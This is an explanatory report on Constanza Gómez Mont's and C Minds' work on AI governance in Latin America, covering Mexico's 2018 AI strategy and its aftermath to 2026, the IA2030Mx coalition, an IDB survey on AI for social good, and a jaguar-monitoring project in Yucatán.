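# Constanza Gómez Mont's public views on AI governance for Latin America

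## Who Constanza Gómez Mont is and where the views are recorded

Constanza Gómez Mont founded and runs C Minds, a women-led organisation that writes policy proposals and carries out technology projects in Latin America. C Minds helped with the preparatory work for the artificial intelligence (AI) strategy that Mexico's government launched in 2018. Gómez Mont has since worked on AI ethics with UNESCO, the World Economic Forum and the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB). In recent years the work has moved towards climate and wildlife conservation.

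Most of it falls under AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and practices that steer how people build and use AI. This includes engineering standards and a health ministry's rules about which software hospitals may buy, as well as legislation. A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for developing, using and regulating AI. Some strategies have funding and legal force and others have neither, so the launch of one is weak evidence that action will follow.

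C Minds favours multistakeholder governance, in which companies, universities, civil society groups and governments make policy together. Its appeal is that each group brings knowledge the others lack and is more likely to follow rules it helped write. The usual objection is that companies help draft the rules meant to restrain them. The term "Global South" refers to the lower- and middle-income countries of Latin America, Africa and Asia as a group with less say over technology rules. It covers very different places (Mexico belongs to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies), but it is somewhat useful for discussing who writes the rules for AI.

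### C Minds

Claudia Del Pozo, who directs one of C Minds' labs, said in an interview with Gozain (2022), *Working Toward the Ethical, Responsible Use of AI*, that C Minds started operating in 2012. The 2024 speaker biography on World AI Cannes' *Constanza Gomez Mont* page credits Gómez Mont with 17 years of initiatives "through C Minds", which would put the start at about 2007. The 17 years probably cover Gómez Mont's whole career. An undated first-person biography, the World Economic Forum's *Constanza Gomez-Mont*, mentions 15 years in "the development field" and lists C Minds as one item among several.

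Descriptions of C Minds vary with the year and the audience. World Summit AI's *Speaker Spotlight* (2019) introduced it as an "impact technology agency" with bases in San Francisco and Mexico City. Elsewhere it is called an "action tank" or a "think-and-do-tank", and Del Pozo used both "think tank" and "innovation agency" in the same interview. Its activities are more consistent, and staff write policy recommendations, run pilot projects and train public officials. Some of this is contract work. Del Pozo told Gozain that C Minds may first work for a company as a contractor, through a tender, and that such companies often come back to design a new project with it.

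C Minds has several units. The AI for Good Lab handled the Mexican policy work. The Eon Resilience Lab, which Del Pozo directs, was formally set up during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI for Climate covers environmental projects. Biographies describe it as a global initiative that Gómez Mont founded, but its staff list C Minds as their employer.

C Minds also co-founded IA2030Mx, a Mexican coalition of companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies formed in 2018 to work on AI policy. In the western state of Jalisco, it co-founded fAIr Jalisco, a "living lab", or place to test a technology or policy under real conditions. The biography on the World Economic Forum site calls it the first in the Global South for AI-driven social policy, but this is Gómez Mont's own description and no comparison is given to support it.

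### Roles in international bodies

Of Gómez Mont's roles, the one at UNESCO has the clearest dates. In March 2020 the agency's Director-General set up an Ad Hoc Expert Group to draft a text on the ethics of AI. According to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the group wrote a first version online between the end of March and the beginning of May. The Director-General appointed its 24 independent experts with geographical balance in mind, and their draft became the basis for talks among governments in 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records 102 member states at those talks.

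The "High Level Group" mentioned in Gómez Mont's biographies is almost certainly the same body. Member states adopted the non-binding UNESCO Recommendation in 2021 but did not sign it as they would a treaty, so the biographies overstate its status when they refer to an agreement that 193 countries "signed". Gómez Mont can fairly be described as one of two dozen people who wrote the first draft. Gómez Mont also sits on the steering committee of UNESCO's platform for women working on AI ethics.

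Gómez Mont chaired the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on AI for Humanity, one of the Forum's temporary expert panels. Hayes, writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reported that there were 40 such councils in the term from October 2020 to September 2021, each with 20 to 30 members from universities, government, business and civil society. None of the biographies say when she was chair, but by April 2024 ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, described her as "former chair" in its profile *Constanza Gómez Mont*.

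The connection with the IDB is through fAIr LAC, the bank's initiative for responsible AI in the region. In *fAIr LAC*, the note that launched the initiative, Cabrol, González and colleagues thank Gómez Mont as one of 16 members of a consultative group. The bank later described C Minds as its collaborator in designing the initiative, which implies more influence. The two accounts can both be accurate, since a person can advise while an organisation works under contract, and in both the bank led the initiative.

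Gómez Mont co-founded a Latin American circle within the ethical standards programme of the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes many of the world's technical standards. She also advised the IEEE on regional coordination. Both facts come from the first-person biography, which has no dates for them.

Gómez Mont's profiles show a turn toward the environment. In 2019 World Summit AI listed her interests as financial innovation, mobility, safety, health and education, but not climate. By 2024 she was directing NaturaTech LAC, which C Minds' founder and IDB Lab, the bank's innovation arm, started that year to apply new technology to biodiversity conservation. ITIF also lists a Yale climate fellowship in 2024, and illuminem's *Constanza Gomez Mont* describes her as a "COP Impact Maker", a title linked to the UN climate conferences. AI still appears in the profiles as a tool for monitoring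 ecosystems and in policies that join digital and environmental aims. The earlier concern with how a whole country should govern AI is now a smaller part of her public profile.

### Biographies and partners

Almost everything above about the career, apart from the dates of the UNESCO group and the IDB acknowledgement, comes from biographies that Gómez Mont wrote or probably supplied. The one on the World Economic Forum site is in the first person ("I am the founder of C Minds"). Others are in the third person but share wording, including the phrase "models of collective intelligence", so five websites with the same claim may amount to one source. This is normal for speaker profiles, and most of the claims are plausible and could in principle be checked. The biographies are good evidence that a role existed, but they don't reliably show how much it mattered.

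Accounts differ on who created Mexico's AI strategy. Gómez Mont's first-person biography says C Minds worked on a 2018 policy paper that "catalyzed" a government strategy. *Mexico*, an article by Zapata and Gomez-Mont for the public-policy website Apolitical, also credits the government, saying the Office of the President launched the strategy in March 2018. Del Pozo, however, told Gozain in 2022 that C Minds "authored" the strategy in 2019 with the British Embassy and the consultancy Oxford Insights, and illuminem credits Gómez Mont personally with pioneering its development. The first two accounts are more reliable because they distinguish the consultants' report from the government's plan, and a co-author of the Apolitical article took part from the government side.

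The profile *Constanza Gomez Mont*, from the Washington think tank New America, lists partners that the other profiles leave out. It describes Gómez Mont as an adviser and partner to "governments and multilateral organizations such as" the IDB, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Huawei and the United Nations, though four of the six are companies. The Cannes biography has nearly the same sentence without the names.

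Two of the four have a known project with C Minds. In the 2022 interview, Del Pozo described an AI governance experiment that C Minds was leading with Meta and the IDB, with support from INAI, then Mexico's transparency and data-protection authority. The experiment was meant to produce public policy recommendations, so a company with a large stake in AI rules was a partner in drafting advice about them. CNW's press release *Lancement de la deuxième phase du projet de protection Tech4Nature* (2025) names C Minds as local partner in a jaguar conservation project with Huawei, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), Mexico's environment ministry and the government of Yucatán. The New America profile lists no project with Microsoft or Google.

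The biographies mention public money and public bodies more often. Besides the IDB and the UN, they name the World Bank, the British government, the German development agency GIZ and UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute. Britain was involved earliest, when its embassy in Mexico commissioned the 2018 report.

None of this shows that a partner influenced any of the text. Anyone who believes in multistakeholder policy will end up working with companies, and C Minds has never hidden that it does. But when C Minds recommends partnership between government and industry, it is also recommending the arrangement it works under, so its advice on that point deserves somewhat less weight than the same advice from someone with nothing to gain.

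### The texts and their authors

Six texts matter most, and only one of them is Gómez Mont's alone.

- June 2018: *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico*, by C Minds and Oxford Insights. Malta Business Weekly gives the month and the British Embassy as the commissioning body; Zapata and Gomez-Mont have the Mexican and British governments commissioning it together. The OECD cites it as the work of Martinho-Truswell and others.
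- 30 May 2020: a survey of AI projects in the region, which the IDB published. Gómez Mont, Del Pozo and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good in Latin America and the Caribbean*, are four authors, the other two being Cristina Martínez Pinto and Ana Victoria Martín del Campo Alcocer.
- 4 June 2020: a policy brief on the Mexican strategy, by Gomez-Mont and Zapata (2020), in *Mexico*, which CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America, published.
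- Undated, but from the pandemic: the Apolitical article, with the same title and the same two authors. Enrique Zapata was then an executive at CAF working on data and new technologies.
- June 2022: the World Economic Forum's *A Blueprint for Equity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence*, by the council that Gómez Mont chaired at some point.
- October 2025: the World Economic Forum's *Global Biodiversity Week in Colombia could move the dial on nature financing* (2025), which the World Economic Forum lists on its author page for Gómez Mont.

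If the report listed first came out in June 2018, it appeared three months after the strategy it supposedly laid the foundation for. The most likely explanation is that officials had the findings before publication.

CAF's summary describes the policy brief as an account by "the leaders of the initiative from government and civil society". Gómez Mont is evidently the civil society leader and Zapata the government one. The brief and the article are therefore participants' accounts of their own project, and are more useful for learning what the participants meant to do than whether it worked. Similarly, people from the organisation that helped design fAIr LAC wrote the IDB survey, one of fAIr LAC's first publications.

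The 2022 paper is the hardest to attribute to any individual. The council prepared it through monthly meetings, anonymous interviews and a workshop for members of another Forum group. The World Economic Forum (2022) quoted five people in its press release, but not Gómez Mont. A chair presumably agreed with the paper's general direction, but attributing any particular recommendation to Gómez Mont would be guesswork.

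The 2025 article is the only text published under Gómez Mont's name alone. It is about funding for conservation, describes with enthusiasm events and investment schemes in which NaturaTech LAC is a partner, and mentions AI only in passing. All of Gómez Mont's signed writing on AI governance itself therefore has co-authors. There is also one recorded discussion, a panel called "Harnessing AI for Carbon Neutrality" that ITIF held on 24 April 2024, which is also about the environment.

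Little of the record comes from the founder herself. Other people at C Minds are often the ones quoted, and their views can't be assumed to be hers. Del Pozo, for example, is the guest on the podcast episode *AI Ethics and Governance for Latin America*, whose title also fits Gómez Mont's interests. Del Pozo also told Gozain that regulators should judge "black-box" algorithms, whose workings nobody can readily inspect, case by case, and that a complete ban would be premature. The question is disputed, and nothing in the interview connects Gómez Mont to Del Pozo's position.

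The same goes for Martínez Pinto, who ran the AI for Good Lab and argued for a Mexican AI strategy in an interview with Malta Business Weekly, citing competitiveness and wider access to knowledge about AI. Martínez Pinto and Del Pozo co-wrote the IDB survey with Gómez Mont, so all three share the views in it, but Martínez Pinto and Del Pozo speak only for themselves in their interviews.

Regina Cervera, who coordinates the jaguar project for C Minds, writes that technology "is not the goal, it is the infrastructure" in *From data to impact* (Cervera, 2026), a guest post on the website of the Huawei and IUCN partnership. Huawei had published the post on its own blog six days earlier, with a notice that the opinions were the author's own.

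## What Gómez Mont draws from Mexico's 2018 AI strategy

Gómez Mont gives her fullest advice on how a government should develop an AI strategy in the Apolitical article she wrote with Enrique Zapata during the pandemic. She and Zapata describe Mexico's process in three steps (a readiness report, a strategy and a national coalition) and offer it to other governments as "a blueprint". They contrast the approaches of Asia, North America and Europe, and warn that countries without their own path may have to follow someone else's. By the time they wrote, Mexico's government had mostly stopped work on the strategy.

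### The readiness report

C Minds and the British consultancy Oxford Insights wrote the report, *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico*. Zapata and Gómez Mont say it summarises the views of more than 80 Mexican experts. Cristina Martínez Pinto of C Minds told Malta Business Weekly that the team interviewed 68, so the higher figure may include people who contributed in other ways.

The strategy's recommendations cover governance and public services, research and development, skills and education, data infrastructure, and ethics and regulation. The article describes them in general terms, such as using AI in health and social care, teaching coding early and releasing reusable public data. DataGovHub's *Mexico AI Strategy*, a summary from George Washington University, lists more specific proposals: an AI steering group, an Office for AI to support the strategy across ministries, a national research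 centre, a "data sandbox" where researchers and companies could share data, updated privacy laws, and an ethics council to issue guidelines and quality marks. Most of these need public money or a change in the law, so only a government could deliver them.

According to the article, 19% of Mexican jobs, or 9.8 million, could be exposed to automation within 15 years. Newer estimates vary a lot. Mexico News Daily's *Banamex report sees 30% of formal jobs in Mexico being replaced* gives a higher share, but only of formal jobs, while the 2018 figures imply a total of about 52 million jobs, roughly the whole workforce. *Inteligencia artificial y desarrollo en economías emergentes* (Martínez-Del Campo, Niño-Mendoza and Moreno-Brid, 2026) cites work by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization which found that generative AI could affect 26% to 38% of jobs in Latin America but fully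 automate only 2% to 5%. The 19% estimate was a reasonable argument for having a strategy in 2018, but it is a poor basis for planning now because it predates ChatGPT and doesn't separate jobs that would change from jobs that would disappear.

### The strategy of March 2018

The Office of the President launched the strategy in March 2018. Zapata and Gomez-Mont list five actions:

- create an AI subcommission, led by the Office of the President, with industry, civil society, universities and some local governments taking part;
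- document how industry uses AI and what it needs, a job for the telecommunications industry chamber, and identify good practice within government;
- put the report's medium- and long-term recommendations out to public consultation;
- support Mexico's leadership on AI in forums such as the OECD and the G20;
- promote continuity between administrations by working towards an official national AI policy.

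The last action shows that the document was a plan for developing a future policy. After the report was published, Martínez Pinto likewise spoke to Malta Business Weekly about input "toward a future Mexican AI strategy".

The promised consultation also supports the idea that officials had the report's findings before its publication in June, since the recommendations had to be written before officials could consult anyone on them. UNESCO's 2024 assessment of Mexico's readiness for AI, *Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial*, places a government initiative before the report. But UNESCO based that history on the Apolitical article, so it can't be used to check the article.

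Claims about who wrote the strategy probably conflict because people use "strategy" for both the consultants' report and the government's list of five actions. DataGovHub treats the report as Mexico's national strategy, and in that sense Del Pozo's "authored" is partly right. For the list, "catalyzed", the word in Gómez Mont's World Economic Forum biography, fits better.

Martínez Pinto's claim to Malta Business Weekly was more modest and easier to check. She said the recommendations led to the AI subcommission and the IA2030Mx coalition. DataGovHub's list includes a steering group, which makes the claim about the subcommission plausible.

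The government also issued general principles for AI and a tool for assessing the risks of automated systems in public bodies. The OECD's *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide* dates them to 2018 and names the AI subcommission among the bodies responsible. According to Zapata and Gomez-Mont, Mexico also led the formation of a UN working group with 34 participating countries, and led the emerging-technology group of a regional network on digital government.

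Zapata and Gómez Mont conclude that this work made it possible to build "the legal bases" for governing AI in the public sector. That seems generous, because they cite no act of Congress and a new president can leave a subcommission idle. UNESCO's 2024 list of public bodies able to shape AI governance in Mexico didn't include the AI subcommission.

### The coalition

IA2030Mx was meant to keep the work going outside government. Zapata and Gomez-Mont say it grew from 10 institutions to more than 110 (the OECD counts nine founders). Martínez Pinto told Malta Business Weekly that IA2030Mx's national survey on AI had more than 1,500 respondents, from every state.

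At the end of 2019 the coalition, chaired by C Minds, began to draft recommendations for a national strategy "bottom-up". Its six working groups covered ethics; government and public services; research; skills; data and cybersecurity; and Mexicans abroad. The first five match the five areas of the 2018 report almost exactly. The drafting was less bottom-up than that term suggests, because C Minds had co-written the outline before anyone else joined. But UNESCO credits more than 400 people with contributing to the agenda, which the OECD dates to 2020.

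### Five recommendations to other governments

Zapata and Gomez-Mont end with five recommendations, each with a short reason.

1. Measure where the government and the wider AI sector stand, because a government needs this to make informed decisions and draw up an action plan.
2. Form partnerships across sectors and open channels for participation, so that efforts line up and the strategy takes in a range of perspectives.
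3. Involve other branches and levels of government, to keep up momentum and make a national agenda possible.
4. Keep human rights and shared benefits at the centre, so that AI doesn't widen existing social gaps.
5. Find public and private funding, because a strategy meant to change a country over the long run won't last without it.

The 2018 team began by measuring where Mexico stood, mapping the main actors in Mexican AI, but the result quickly went out of date. Six years later, UNESCO's first recommendation was to map the AI ecosystem. A benchmark is useful if someone acts on it soon. Otherwise, the next government has to pay for a new one.

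The record on participation is mixed. Experts and institutions had many ways to take part, and C Minds treated the report as a "living document" that anyone could edit online. But DataGovHub lists "No" for whether the government consulted the public on its strategy, even though public consultation was one of the five actions. A coalition of 110 institutions is broad for technology policy, but it mostly includes people who already work on the subject.

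On human rights, Mexico had the 2018 principles and a fairly strong body of existing law. UNESCO found that the constitution and statutes already covered matters such as discrimination and personal data. However, it said that without a national plan, the country lacked the mechanisms to apply those principles to AI. This supports the recommendation, but it also means that putting rights at the centre of a text achieves little by itself.

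The other two recommendations, on involving more of the state and on funding, look like lessons from what went wrong. The subcommission belonged to the executive and answered to the Office of the President, so it depended on one administration. Martínez Pinto had named the change of administrations as the main threat to a strategy, and thought a strategy needed champions among legislators and public servants at every level. The article gives no budget for any of the five actions. Zapata and Gómez Mont never say that Mexico neglected state involvement or funding. Their advice would have been more useful if they had, because another government could have seen which parts of the Mexican approach to copy and which to change.

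### Is it a blueprint?

Zapata and Gomez-Mont acknowledge the main problem, which is that much of the government's digital work "took a halt" after the 2018 election as priorities changed. They argue that this shouldn't overshadow the progress, since Mexico was the first country in Latin America with an AI strategy and the coalition was "stronger than ever".

Mexico's 2018 strategy failed at one of its own five aims, continuity between administrations. The government launched it in March of its last year in office, with an election due that July, and Mexico abandoned it at the first change of administration. Being first was still an achievement, and the design could be good, but a government that copies it with the same timing should expect a similar result.

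Later assessments are harsher. In 2024 the Wilson Center blog post *Mexico's Bet on Artificial Intelligence* described efforts to develop a national strategy as "stalled". The post came out of a collaboration with the Eon Institute, which Del Pozo founded in 2023. According to the Wilson Center's *Claudia del Pozo*, the institute is an independent spin-out of the area she ran at C Minds. The assessment is more believable because it came from a setting friendly to the coalition's work.

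The Wilson Center also reported that Mexico fell from 22nd to 68th in a government AI readiness index published by Oxford Insights, which also co-wrote the 2018 report. The two ranks aren't comparable. UNESCO explains that the first edition, which it dates to 2017, covered only the 35 countries then in the OECD, while the 2023 edition covered 193. Mexico went from the bottom half of a small, mostly rich group to the top 40% of nearly all the world's countries. The fall is often quoted, and slides from a 2025 forum by Secihti, Mexico's science ministry, repeat it as a loss of 46 places.

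Mexico's ranking still fell. In the first edition it ranked above 13 OECD countries, including Chile, Poland and Portugal, but UNESCO found that all 13 had overtaken it by 2023. Mexico is now last of the original 35 unless some of the 21 countries that were ahead of it have since dropped behind. Part of the index rewards having a strategic vision for AI, so some of the fall reflects Mexico's lack of a strategy rather than a separate decline. If the first edition was indeed from 2017, Mexico's 22nd place came before the strategy and can't be credited to it.

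UNESCO found that in 2024 the Mexican government had no AI plan or strategy in force and no federal budget item for AI. The Digital Strategy for 2021 to 2024 didn't cover AI and dealt largely with austerity and the use of existing equipment. Federal spending on computing equipment fell from 0.69% of programmable spending in 2018 to 0.56% in 2023. Mexico scored 8.33 out of 100 for strategy in the 2023 Latin American AI Index, against a regional average of 35.41.

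### What the coalition could and couldn't do

IA2030Mx survived the change of government, which is the best evidence for Zapata and Gómez Mont's reply. Dora-Luz Flores, an engineering professor in Baja California, credits it with research, international contacts and training. But Flores (2025), in *Creating a national lead agency for artificial intelligence*, names no particular result and lists securing steady funding among its continuing problems. Flores also blames the government's austerity policy for keeping Mexico a user of foreign technology.

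OECD's *Mexican National AI Agenda* gives a small budget of about €120,000 a year, or €20,000 for each of the six working groups. The coalition's board writes its own progress reports, and the results of the evaluation aren't public. The OECD lists the agenda as an active national strategy that began in 2018. Its entry combines the coalition's six themes with objectives that match the government's five actions almost word for word. UNESCO's findings contradict the impression this gives that one strategy ran without a break.

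The coalition kept AI policy under discussion in Mexico, and such a group can keep experts in touch and have a draft ready when a government becomes interested again. But it can't replace the budget or legal mandate needed to fund a research centre, order a ministry to assess an algorithm before using it, or penalise a company. Recommendations prepared for Mexico's telecoms regulator, the IFT, similarly describe the efforts of academic and business organisations as "insufficient" because continuous, coordinated government action was missing. Zapata and Gómez Mont themselves conclude that the role of governments is "crucial", which is at odds with their defence of the coalition.

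A second coalition, the National Alliance for Artificial Intelligence (ANIA), started in the Senate in April 2023. The OECD names it, along with "other actors", as responsible for carrying out the IA2030Mx agenda. ANIA then produced its own proposal for 2024 to 2030, which Robles Belmont and Sued (2026) analysed in *Imaginarios de la inteligencia artificial en México*. Their findings are about that proposal, not the agenda that C Minds helped write, but they are relevant to what coalitions tend to ask for.

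Robles Belmont and Sued compared ANIA's proposal with two OECD papers. In the OECD papers, the state invests in large-scale computing and restricts dangerous uses of AI, while in ANIA's proposal it mainly attracts private investment and relies more on awareness and education than on regulation. They conclude that Mexico has no stable, shared vision of AI, only the competing visions of small groups that hope to lead. The comparison is a little unfair because one of the OECD papers is about computing capacity and was bound to stress hardware. Even so, a group of companies, academics and officials will find it easier to agree on training than on rules that cost some members money, and the IA2030Mx agenda may have the same weakness.

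### Mexico's AI policy up to late 2026

The federal government returned to AI policy under Claudia Sheinbaum, who became president in October 2024. Mexico Centered's 2025 podcast episode *Mexico’s Artificial Intelligence Future Pt. 1*, with Del Pozo as a guest, spoke of "renewed hope" after Sheinbaum created the Agency for Digital Transformation and Telecommunications (ATDT). The ATDT has a broader role than the dedicated AI agency that a deputy proposed in October 2023. Flores described that proposal as still needing to pass through Congress.

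The first results were limited. A December 2025 column in Mexico Business News noted that the government had missed its October deadline for a promised national AI laboratory, presented a Mexican language model without technical documentation, and announced a supercomputer, Coatlicue, that it had not yet built.

On 29 January 2026 the science ministry and the ATDT presented a declaration of ethics and good practice. According to Secihti's *Presentan Declaración de ética y buenas prácticas* (2026), it rests on ten "Chapultepec principles". Some are quite demanding, such as the principles that a decision nobody can explain should not be automated and that a human must answer for every decision made with AI's help. Another is that AI is better governed when people decide collectively, which is close to what Gómez Mont has argued. But the principles are voluntary and non-binding. The government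 had already issued AI principles and an impact guide in 2018, so on paper the declaration partly returned Mexico to its position eight years earlier.

Mexico's AI legislation has moved slowly. In July, El Economista's *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026) reported that the general AI law announced by the Senate was still pending, while companies already faced scattered rules on matters such as the cloning of artists and the use of algorithms at work. By September, Congress was aiming for a law by the end of the year, according to ABC Color's *México avanza hacia una ley de IA entre alertas* (2026).

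That month the federal government also presented a National AI Plan. Aristegui Noticias' *México busca consolidar 'soberanía tecnológica' con Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) describes it as a mix of ethical regulation, training and control over infrastructure. Salazar's *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (PNIA)* (2026) points out that the plan takes up the Chapultepec principles and emphasizes Coatlicue. The plan gives the state the larger role in infrastructure that Robles Belmont and Sued had found missing from ANIA's proposal.

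Carrying out the plan will be harder. El Economista's *México tiene una política de IA, pero está rezagada* (2026) reported that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, placed Mexico at the bottom of its sample for government capacity to implement AI policy, and that the plan's projects were only starting. Two weeks later, the specialists quoted by ABC Color said the country still lacked a national vision for AI. Late in the year, others quoted in Periódico Zócalo's *México se rezaga en inteligencia artificial por falta de coordinación* complained of dispersed efforts and of bills that had not added up to a policy.

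Mexico's position is better than these complaints suggest. Hora Cero's October column *La Estrategia Nacional de IA* (2026) reported that Mexico ranked eighth of 18 countries in the 2025 Latin American AI Index, with 47.03 points against a regional average of 42.63. Chile, the regional leader, was 23.5 points ahead of Mexico. Years without a working strategy left Mexico well behind Chile but still slightly above average, so a strategy is probably only one of several things that matter.

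No public account credits the new plan to IA2030Mx. The ministry credits the Chapultepec principles only to itself and the ATDT. Officials had not forgotten the earlier work, since Secihti's 2025 slides mention both the 2018 strategy and the 2020 agenda. The columnist in Hora Cero, who apparently had forgotten both documents or didn't think they counted, wrote in October 2026 that Mexico was publishing its "first" national AI strategy.

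## Data and AI for social good in the regional survey and the jaguar project

Much of Gómez Mont's work outside national strategies falls under AI for social good, the use of AI for public purposes such as health, education, social services or conservation. The main examples are the survey of Latin America and the Caribbean that she wrote with three co-authors and the IDB published in 2020, and Tech4Nature Mexico, which C Minds and its partners have run in Yucatán since 2022 to monitor jaguars.

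### fAIr LAC and the 2020 survey

Cabrol and colleagues intended fAIr LAC, the IDB's initiative for responsible AI, mainly for social services. They list education, health, social protection, labour markets, and gender and diversity. The bank would run experiments and pilot projects and write ethical evaluation models and guides for governments, entrepreneurs and civil society. The initiative would therefore both promote AI and supply the tools for judging it. Combining these roles helps because people who have run a pilot know where such systems fail. But an initiative that exists to spread AI has a reason to conclude that most systems should be adjusted rather than stopped, and following its guides would be voluntary.

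In the survey, Gómez Mont and colleagues described the region as a whole and then 12 countries one by one, to make existing AI projects for the common good better known. A ministry thinking about buying a system could in principle learn from neighbouring countries. But a country snapshot can't show whether a project helped anyone, because that requires a comparison, for example with similar people who didn't get the service.

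The survey presents AI as a "supporting tool" for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a list of social and environmental targets for 2030. It also stresses the need to "speed up the response" to the region's problems. These ideas are compatible, but they lead to different choices when a ministry must decide whether to delay a system for more testing.

As safeguards, Gómez Mont and colleagues point to fAIr LAC's tools, which are meant to "guarantee minimum standards" and improve the quality of data and models. "Guarantee" is too strong a word for voluntary tools, but the link between data quality and harm is sound. If a school system uses software trained on past records to predict which pupils will drop out, and rural schools kept poor records, the software will miss rural pupils who need help, even if nobody intends it to.

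The *Latin American Index of Artificial Intelligence 2025*, which covers 19 countries, found that the region produces large volumes of data but that much of it isn't available for building AI systems. Governments had made progress on data capacity and governance, but availability remained weak in most countries, with the exceptions of Ecuador, Guatemala, Peru and Paraguay.

The same index gives a more current picture of the region than the 2020 snapshots. It lists nine countries with national AI strategies, but only a minority of them have updated their strategies, given them a budget or made concrete plans to carry them out. Latin America and the Caribbean attract 1.12% of global AI investment. Brazil has more than 90% of the region's computing power, and more than half of the region lacks high-performance infrastructure. A state government or small university that wants to use AI will therefore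 often have to use a foreign company's servers, as the partners did in Yucatán.

### How the jaguar monitoring works

Huawei and IUCN launched Tech4Nature in 2020 as a global partnership to use technology in conservation. Its Mexican project began in May 2022 in the Dzilam de Bravo State Reserve, an area of mangrove, low forest and savannah on the Yucatán coast. C Minds coordinates the work with the state government, the Polytechnic University of Yucatán, local people and Rainforest Connection, a non-profit that specialises in acoustic monitoring.

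By September 2022, according to Huawei's *A Species in Focus*, the team had installed 20 motion-triggered cameras and 60 audio recorders. The cameras covered 19.4 square kilometres, just under 3% of the 690-square-kilometre reserve. Local leaders helped choose the sites, according to Panorama's *Harnessing the power of AI and community centered approaches to monitor Jaguars*. Two local guides, Juan Castillo and his friend Benjamín, look after the equipment. Castillo grew up in a family that hunted and kept cattle there and thought it right to kill jaguars to defend the herd. Benjamín is a former hunter.

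Most of the devices have no network connection. *Balam and artificial intelligence, protection and monitoring of a Yucatan nature reserve* (Alvarez, 2023) reports that project members change the memory cards about every 40 days and take the full ones to the university's laboratories. Only two of the original cameras could send pictures straight to Huawei's cloud. IUCN (2024) describes the data collection as "real-time", but most of the pictures arrive weeks after they were taken. This makes the system much more useful for learning how animals use the reserve than for catching poachers.

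The pictures go through ModelArts, Huawei's platform for building and running AI models. The project uses convolutional neural networks, which learn visual patterns from labelled examples, to find the pictures that contain a jaguar and identify which jaguar it is. Each jaguar can be identified by its spots because no two have the same pattern. Yucatán Ahora reported that eight data-engineering students at the university built the algorithms.

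The students had too few examples because a rare animal seldom walks past a camera, so they added animal pictures from other sources. They also had no experience with jaguars, which the partners thought could bias the models, so a wild cat biologist trained the students and checked their work. This is a small, practical example of the data quality concern raised in the 2020 survey, and the partners seem to have handled it sensibly.

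Panorama gives the image algorithm a precision of 93%, while Alvarez calls the same figure accuracy. A precision of 93% means that 93 of every 100 pictures marked "jaguar" do show one, but it does not measure how many jaguars the software missed. Accuracy is the share of all pictures labeled correctly, which can mislead when the animal is rare. If one picture in 100 showed a jaguar, software that never reported one would be 99% accurate. Neither account distinguishes between detecting a jaguar and telling individual jaguars apart, which is harder and matters more for the count.

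Jaguars are fairly quiet, so the recorders pick up more about the reserve's other animals. Arbimon, Rainforest Connection's platform, compares the recordings with known calls, and local experts check the results. The team found more species in areas with more low-canopy forest. Here too it had few training examples for rare species, so it put the recorders out several times in different seasons to get more. By May 2026 the project had recorded more than 147 species, 40 of them endangered, according to Tech4Nature (2026).

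### How many jaguars?

In May 2023 Huawei (2023) announced that the team had identified at least five jaguars in the reserve: two males, a female and two cubs. The published total rose to seven by July 2024, nine by April 2025 (AAP, *Phase Two of Tech4Nature Jaguar Protection Project Launched in Mexico*) and 16 by 2026.

In her April 2026 article, Cervera of C Minds puts the first-year total at three. She is probably leaving out the two cubs.

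The count of jaguars, which rose from three to 16, is a running total of different animals. It can only go up, so the rise doesn't show that the population grew. The team also had more time and, by 2026, 26 cameras. Some of the 16 may have died or moved away, and other jaguars may live in parts of the reserve without cameras. Castillo and Benjamín Campos told Yucatán Ahora that there are more than 40. Their figure is based on tracks and long experience and could include some animals twice, but the cameras covered so little of the reserve at first that there is no good reason to dismiss it.

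When the first five jaguars were confirmed, Huawei (2023) said that experts hadn't known whether the reserve had any. The team had put its cameras where people had already seen jaguars, and Castillo's family had lived alongside them for decades. The project added a valuable record that scientists and officials would accept, but it did not discover the jaguars.

### What AI can take credit for

AI's most valuable contribution to the project is sorting data. The project has analysed more than 100,000 images and 600,000 audio recordings. If each recording lasted only a minute, listening to them all would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, which no state environment ministry would pay for.

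The case for AI is weaker for identifying individual jaguars. A trained biologist can compare the spots of 16 animals by eye once somebody has found the jaguar pictures. Most of the new knowledge about jaguars probably came from four years of cameras in the forest. AI made the pictures easier to use, and would matter more in a network covering many reserves. Cervera says the project's BioScanner platform is meant to combine data across species, territories and institutions.

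The biggest claim is about land. The protected area grew from 69,000 to 104,000 hectares within the project's first two years, and Cervera presents this as a sign that "data is becoming policy". Tech4Nature says more cautiously that the project's approach "contributed" to the expansion. (The starting figure is itself a little uncertain, since Alvarez gives the reserve just over 61,000 hectares.)

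Yucatán had another reason to expand it. At the UN biodiversity conference in Montreal in 2022, the state committed to protecting more territory, and in March 2024 its governor signed a pledge to protect over 30% of the state by 2030. The Yucatan Times' *Yucatan will have two new natural protected areas* (2024) reported that this meant enlarging two reserves, Dzilam and Puuc. Officials discussed the commitment at a meeting with the conservation group WWF and the federal agency for protected areas. The article names jaguar habitat as one reason the two reserves matter but doesn't mention AI or Tech4Nature.

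In 2023 the state's own reserves covered 14% of its territory, so the government needed more land to meet its 30% target. Puuc was also due to grow, although the jaguar cameras were in Dzilam. Most likely, the target created the demand for land and the jaguar data helped justify the choice of Dzilam. Without the project the expansion would probably still have happened, perhaps later or with different boundaries.

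WWF and the state also have a joint fund for nine state reserves, including Dzilam. Mexico News Daily's *Yucatán teams with World Wildlife Fund to launch US $20 million fund* reports that US$5.5 million was available at the start and that the state would match it. Any later improvement at Dzilam will have several possible causes.

There is little evidence that the project reduced illegal hunting. Tech4Nature (2023) said after the first year that it had "reportedly decreased", but gave no figures. Panorama attributes the decrease to continuous monitoring combined with a stronger presence of the authorities. Cameras and officials may well deter hunters, but they would do so whether or not a neural network sorted the pictures.

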